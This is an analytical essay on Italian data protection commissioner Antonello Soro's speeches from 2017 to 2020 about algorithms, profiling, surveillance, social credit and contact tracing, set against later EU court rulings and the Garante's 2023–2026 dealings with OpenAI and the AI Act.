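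As of 2026, the law on automated decisions rests largely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first, a December 2023 judgment about a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank or other client relies heavily on it, so the rule can cover a scoring company even when someone else makes the final decision. The same reasoning could apply to a platform like Mevaluate's if employers or clients relied heavily on its ratings.

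The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. This ruling is closer to what Soro had asked for than the Italian ruling of 2023, and it helps people more.

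The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, even when a human makes the final choice. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening article 22 of the GDPR, so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

### "Beautiful and impossible"

Vita, a former senator, doubted in 2017 that law of this kind could work at all. In *L'abnorme bolla spionistica degli algoritmi*, he called Soro's speech that year "beautiful and impossible". He agreed with most of it, but thought its legal tools, though advanced for their time, would be ineffective against companies that track people everywhere. He pointed out that Rodotà himself had warned early on about the limits of relying on rules alone. Vita thought the discussion about what to do had barely started.

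In the speech, Soro conceded that digital technology undermines territory as the basis of the law, but he relied on the GDPR's preventive rules and its reach beyond Europe to make up for this. In 2018 he added that European principles were spreading because foreign companies had to comply with the GDPR, and he pointed to California's new privacy law. He also hoped that the right to move one's data between services would weaken the dominant platforms, especially if the services could work together.

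Vita was right that passing the GDPR would not be enough. In 2017 Soro asked Parliament for many more staff and said that companies and public offices would have to stop treating data protection as just a cost. Blitz Quotidiano's *Soro, Garante della Privacy*, a favourable comment on the 2018 speech, raised the possibility that the regulation was too complex to apply. But Vita's own proposals, to tax the platforms properly and force them to reveal their algorithms, would also need laws and someone to enforce them. The Mevaluate case suggests that disclosure alone would not have achieved what Vita wanted.

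### Fake news and Cambridge Analytica

Soro did not want the state to solve every problem of the internet. In 2017 he noted that people used "fake news" for different things, from plain falsehoods to automated tweets and cyberattacks. In all of them, a story's credibility came to depend on how often people shared it rather than on whether anyone could verify it.

He rejected automated fact-checking because it would further weaken people's critical sense, and criminal law because it would turn the judiciary into a "Tribunal of Truth". He also called it an illusion that new authorities could certify what is true, since a democracy reaches accuracy only through open argument. He preferred education, careful checking of sources and more responsibility for everyone, including the big platforms with their technology and money. This is a reasonable position for a regulator, but it leaves open what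 the platforms should do. Earlier in the same speech he had complained that they were already ruling on free expression and the truth of news, almost as judges in their own cause.

By 2018 he was putting more of the blame on how the platforms make money. Their algorithms show people content similar to what they already like, because this keeps them online longer and brings in more revenue. He used the marketing phrase "Internet of Me" for the result and called it a contradiction, because the internet should be the world outside ourselves but becomes the part of the world that confirms our ideas.

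The Cambridge Analytica affair had become public that March. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had made a personality quiz app for Facebook, which about 300,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, so the company estimated that the quiz may have accessed the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data on to the group behind Cambridge Analytica, which later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

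Soro called the case the tip of an iceberg. He quoted the consultancy's former chief executive, who had boasted of holding four or five thousand pieces of data on every American adult and of using the company's method in more than two hundred elections. In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner concluded, after a long investigation, that the company had probably exaggerated how much data it held.

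Soro then said that suspicious foreign groups appeared to be behind a significant part of the online political advertising in the 2016 US campaign. That was a separate affair, and the known figures do not support the word "significant". Facebook had traced about 3,000 advertisements, costing about $100,000, to a Russian operation. Neither affair is evidence that profiling changed the result.

Soro had stronger evidence when he cited the first findings of the European authorities' joint inquiry, which showed that advertising like Facebook's sends users' data to a great many other companies, mostly without the users' knowledge. That is a problem even if it doesn't change election results. In 2019 the Garante fined Facebook €1 million over the Italian part of the Cambridge Analytica affair, under the law that preceded the GDPR.

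In his 2018 speech, Soro described an economy that treats fragments of people's lives as raw material, and called it a "new extractive capitalism". This is close to "surveillance capitalism", the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy that profits from collecting and predicting behaviour. Soro did not use that term or "algocracy" (rule by algorithm) in 2017 or 2018.

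## 2019–2020: Rule by algorithm, surveillance and the pandemic

### 2019: Algocracy

Both terms first appeared in the yearly speech on 7 May 2019. Soro used "algocracy" once, in the heading of a section on surveillance, and did not define it. The sociologist A. Aneesh had applied the word in the 2000s to the way software governs people at work, and the philosopher John Danaher applied it to politics in 2016. Danaher worried that algorithmic decisions could work well but lack legitimacy, because the people affected could not understand them or take part in them. Soro made a similar argument, with examples ranging from warfare to fertility treatment.

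He said that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following written rules, had become powerful enough to make people fear its unscrupulous use in war. He added that "cognitive microchips" could produce mobile robots that imitate human perception and decision-making, while international law remained uncertain. He said no more on the subject, and the Garante could have done little about it anyway, since the GDPR does not cover national defence.

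He then turned to algorithms that assess whether an embryo is fit to implant, or how likely a hospital patient is to survive. If these contain prejudices about gender, ethnicity or class, he said, they may repeat "in geometric progression" the discrimination they were meant to end. He gave no figures, but the worry about scale is sound, because one program can make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a prejudiced doctor harms only his or her own patients. Five months later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described such a case in *Science*. A program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care predicted how much they would cost and used that to judge how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on black patients, they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, which could happen without anyone being prejudiced.

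Soro said that profiling and "nudging", which steers people's choices without forbidding any, had spread from commerce to elections. He cited Cambridge Analytica and a new EU rule that penalised the misuse of personal data to influence European elections. He also drew on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that a class rules partly by winning cultural consent. Soro argued that a few companies win this consent through "permanent persuasion", and that their algorithms favour content that unites people against a convenient enemy.

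Later experiments give this only modest support. During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and found no measurable change in polarisation. In a 2025 experiment on X, changing how much hostile partisan content people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party, but only by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment can show what years of ranked feeds do to a whole society.

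Soro's largest claim was that state sovereignty, once based on the exclusive right to use force, now rests on command of computing power, which democracies must therefore bring under ethical, political and legal control. Earlier in the same speech, he had described data as the prize in the rivalry between the United States and China. The difference between data and computing power matters for a data protection authority, which can restrict the use of data but has no say over who owns the computers.

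His remedies were again those of the GDPR: transparency, a right to contest decisions and human intervention. This time he conceded that machines can reduce errors and the misuse of discretion, but he still thought they could not replace human judgement, because democratic decisions also require participation and access. This is a better argument than saying that machines make mistakes, because it still applies when they improve. But it leaves open what to do when nobody can explain the more accurate decision.

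He also returned to reputational ratings with a new objection. He argued that judging people by tendencies inferred from their past deprives them of "the right to the present", because it takes no account of what they are doing now.

### China and "surveillance capitalism"

Soro argued that the United States and China had gained their lead by collecting data on a massive scale under lax rules. He thought the Americans had begun to change course after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the Schrems judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on transferring data to the US. China seemed to him to be moving the other way. Weak privacy law and state direction of the economy let information pass freely between internet companies and the government, which could reuse it for anything from national security to promoting AI.

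His main example was social credit, a system that he said monitors people in detail and penalises behaviour considered socially undesirable, even by shutting them out of certain schools and welfare services. He thought this "life by points" suggested a new digital totalitarianism, based on "a real surveillance capitalism".

Shoshana Zuboff used the term differently. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published in English that January, she described private companies that collect more data about behaviour than their services need. To make a profit, they use the data to predict what people will do, sell the predictions to advertisers and other clients, and then steer people so that the predictions come true. Zuboff also discussed Chinese social credit, but as a state's use of similar methods for social rather than market results. She distinguished this kind of power from totalitarianism,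 in which the state wants to possess people's minds. Those who hold the power she described don't care what people believe as long as their behaviour is predictable.

Soro merged ideas that Zuboff had kept apart when he applied her term "surveillance capitalism" to the Chinese state. He did so because he had argued since 2014 that commercial data ends up serving the state, and China looked like the extreme case. But the term loses much of its force when it describes a foreign government, because Zuboff had aimed it at Google and Facebook. In *Gogna mediatica-giudiziaria*, Razzante (2019) treated Soro's warning of digital totalitarianism as starting from China's very particular situation.

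His description of social credit was partly wrong, as was much of the Western press coverage it reflected in 2019. Scholars such as Jeremy Daum and Vincent Brussee have shown that China has no single score for each citizen. The name covers several loosely connected things: blacklists kept by courts and ministries, records of whether companies obey regulations, and local pilot schemes, some of which did award points. Sesame Credit, which many reports confused with the state system, was a private company's voluntary score. Much of the official system is ordinary files that offices share, with little AI involved.

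However, people who ignore a court order to pay a debt can be barred from buying air tickets or sending their children to expensive private schools. Soro probably had these penalties in mind. In late 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing penalties without a legal basis.

Soro did not mention a better example, a police app in Xinjiang that Human Rights Watch had analysed in a report published six days before the speech. The app combined data on the region's residents and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. China has since adopted a general privacy law, which took effect in November 2021, but it restrains companies much more than it does the police.

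### Why he opposed paying people for their data

In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had proposed a "data dividend" that would give internet users a share of the wealth companies make from their data. Soro discussed the idea without naming Newsom. He accepted that it was meant to correct a great imbalance, but objected that it still treated personal data as something to sell. He argued that data is both an economic resource and the object of a fundamental right, and that people do not normally sell their rights. He feared a new digital underclass, a "Fifth Estate" of people who give up their freedom for services that only seem free.

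Paying people for their data would have done little for equality, even though people already hand it over and companies keep all the money if they don't pay. Facebook's entire profit for 2018, shared among its monthly users, came to less than $10 each. Payments that small would tempt mainly those who most need the money, as Soro feared.

He preferred to make the market work better. He again recommended letting people move their data between services, and added that regulators could treat evasive privacy notices as unfair commercial practices and the unlawful pooling of data as an abuse of a dominant position. Germany's competition authority had taken a similar approach to Facebook that February, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that competition authorities may take breaches of the GDPR into account. The question of price returned in late 2023, this time as a charge to users,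 when Meta, Facebook's owner, began asking Europeans either to accept tracking or to pay for a version without advertisements.

### Phone records, spyware and predictive policing

Italian law lets investigators obtain telephone and internet traffic records up to six years old for terrorism and other serious crimes. Companies cannot know in advance whose records will be needed, so they must keep everyone's. Soro called the rule unequalled in Europe and "a short-sighted challenge" to proportionality, and warned that the courts might strike it down. A year later he noted that the EU directive annulled in 2014 had allowed retention for two years at most. In 2021, after another European judgment, Italy required a judge's approval before prosecutors could obtain the records, but kept the six-year period.

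Italian investigators are allowed to secretly install spyware on a suspect's phone to record conversations through the microphone and copy messages and files. In March 2019, researchers from Security Without Borders revealed that a spyware program called Exodus had been hidden in ordinary-looking apps in Google's store. Anyone could download the apps, and the program did not properly check whether the phone belonged to a target. After this scandal, Soro told Parliament that a mere management error could turn such a tool into a means of mass surveillance, and that the law had left out many safeguards the Garante had suggested.

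In 2020 Soro added objections that apply even when spyware infects only the intended phone. He argued that it is much more invasive than a wiretap and makes it harder to check afterwards what investigators did on the device. Outsiders may also be able to tamper with the evidence if the company involved stores it abroad or on insecure servers. He wanted Parliament to stop extending the list of crimes for which investigators could use spyware.

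The 2019 speech was more balanced on police use of open sources, such as social media posts. Soro said that criminals should not gain an advantage over investigators merely because the law is slow to catch up with technology. But he rejected the "deterministic excesses" of predictive policing, without giving an example. The objection applies more to systems that rate an individual's likelihood of becoming a criminal than to software used in Milan, which looked for patterns in series of shop robberies to predict where the same robbers would strike next. The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni found that the Milan software helped the police solve more of these robberies. The EU's AI Act later made a similar distinction, banning predictions of whether someone will commit a crime that rely solely on profiling or personality traits.

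In his 2019 speech, Soro again complained about newspapers that print private conversations irrelevant to a case. Blitz quotidiano's *Antonello Soro, l'elogio del Garante nell'era della "algocrazia"* praised the speech but objected that concern about wiretaps must never limit the right to report the news.

### The Rousseau dispute

A month before the speech, the Garante had fined the association behind Rousseau, the online voting platform for members of the Five Star Movement, which was then in government. According to the Associated Press (2019), the fine was €50,000, after an earlier one of €32,000, and the association accused Soro of bias because he had been a Democratic Party lawmaker. The Garante rejected the accusation and pointed to its record.

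Blitz quotidiano's *M5S, 50mila euro di multa a Rousseau* reports that, after a two-year inquiry, the Garante concluded that votes on the platform could be manipulated. Administrators shared login details, so nobody could tell which of them had done what. DLA Piper's *First GDPR fine issued in Italy* adds that the platform kept no record of some operations and did too little to make votes anonymous, even though those votes revealed political opinions.

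The accusation was predictable given Soro's past, but his past does not explain why passwords were shared. He also decided with three colleagues, one of whom, Bianchi Clerici, had been a member of parliament for the League, the Five Star Movement's coalition partner when the decision was made.

Without naming Rousseau, Soro said in his speech that a party is free to choose electronic voting but must protect its members from profiling and manipulation, especially when their votes shape what the party does in Parliament. In February 2019, for example, Rousseau's users had voted to shield Matteo Salvini, the interior minister, from trial over migrants held on a coastguard ship, and the party's senators followed. Blitz quotidiano wrote that the long applause for Soro in May might partly have been a response to the attack by Luigi Di Maio, the party's leader and deputy prime minister, after the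 fine.

### 2020: Technology as help

A year later, Soro (2020) opened *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia* with the human body. He said that until a few months before, people had feared being replaced by machines, but now they feared disease. He observed that quarantine, the oldest public health measure, had returned alongside the use of AI to study epidemics and algorithms to help doctors with diagnosis. In 2018 he had instead stressed the dangers of diagnostic software.

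Soro also spoke more warmly of digital life in general, which had let people work, study and meet during lockdown. But he did not want employers to use remote work as an excuse for constant monitoring, and he asked for an effective right to disconnect.

Soro wanted a contact-tracing system that "traced contacts, not people". Italy's app, Immuni, which became available nationwide eight days before the speech, worked roughly this way. Phones near each other exchanged random codes by Bluetooth and stored them. Users who tested positive could upload the codes from their phones, and other phones checked for a match and warned their owners. The system did not need anyone's name or location. South Korea, by contrast, had reconstructed patients' movements from phone locations, card payments and cameras.

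Soro feared that Italy might slide from the Korean approach, which he did not condemn, to the Chinese one, and mistake giving up every freedom for efficiency. He accepted that emergencies justify limits on rights if the limits are proportionate and reversible.

Vita rightly called Immuni a rather fragile choice. Only about a sixth of the population had downloaded it by the end of 2020, and Italy closed it two years later. Because the app protected users' privacy, health officials could not see whom it had warned and had to rely on people to come forward. But tracing also needed staff and tests, and Soro had cautioned against leaving such complex work to technology alone.

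### Tax profiling and the complaint about obstruction

Since 2011 Italian law had allowed the tax agency to profile people by their risk of evasion. By 2020 some critics were saying that the Garante was obstructing this work. Soro replied that this complaint came up constantly in public debate, about court investigations as well as tax, and that it misrepresented the authority's work for political ends. He said the Garante had always supported measures against evasion. It had asked the agency to leave out irrelevant data, secure the rest, and correct errors in the algorithm, all of which made the checks more effective. People also needed to be able to correct false data, or the agency might treat honest taxpayers as evaders. He thought only a fair combination of technology and the "human factor" would make the system legitimate in citizens' eyes.

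This answers part of the complaint well, because inaccurate profiles do waste inspectors' time, but it is incomplete. Some safeguards do restrict the state. In 2019 Soro had told Parliament that the agency's plan for electronic invoices would collect data on potentially every aspect of daily life, and that this was disproportionate even though the aim was legitimate. In objecting, he was limiting tax enforcement, and he could have defended that limit openly.

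A scandal in the Netherlands showed that he was right about the danger, but also that a human check may achieve little. The Dutch tax authority used software to rank childcare benefit claims by risk and wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. The government resigned over this in January 2021. Amnesty International later found that officials reviewed the claims the software flagged but were not told why it had flagged them.

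### Faces, rankings and a change of mind

Soro said he had welcomed a European proposal for a moratorium on facial recognition. He thought the technology could be useful in limited settings, but that everyday use for mere convenience would accustom people to losing their freedom, a danger he called a "slippery slope". If the police were to use it, he wanted national legislation instead of separate local experiments. In December 2021 Parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places, with exceptions for the police and the courts.

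In 2013 Soro had asked companies to disclose their criteria for ranking search results. He now said that when someone searches for a person, how accurate and up to date a result is should count for more than its clicks. News of an acquittal, for instance, should not appear below older links about the charges. The EU's Court of Justice had said much the same in 2019.

By 2020 Soro had changed his mind about how to deal with false news. In 2017 he had rejected automated fact-checking because he thought it would weaken people's critical sense. Now he wanted technical tools to flag potentially unreliable content by "objective criteria", and said that this would stimulate people's critical sense. He did not say who would set the criteria.

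Soro asked Parliament and the government to consider a public cloud for the state's most important data, after a breach at the social security institute exposed people's financial difficulties. Vita welcomed this as a step towards public ownership of the data that Google, Facebook and others hold, and regretted that Soro had not gone that far. But Soro regarded data as part of the person, which is hard to reconcile with anyone owning it, including the state.

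### After 2020

Soro's successor, Pasquale Stanzione, presented a report on 2 July 2026 that describes AI as the driver of rapid social change, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026). He asked Parliament to fill the panel's fourth seat, which had been vacant for almost six months, Radiocor's *Privacy* reported.

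On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, after a data breach. The service returned in April, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the case should have passed to Ireland in February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary there as the company's only European establishment. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

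A 2025 Italian law gave the National Cybersecurity Agency most of the responsibility for inspections and penalties under the AI Act, and gave the Agency for Digital Italy the job of accrediting the bodies that assess AI systems. The Garante keeps its powers over personal data but is not Italy's main AI supervisor.
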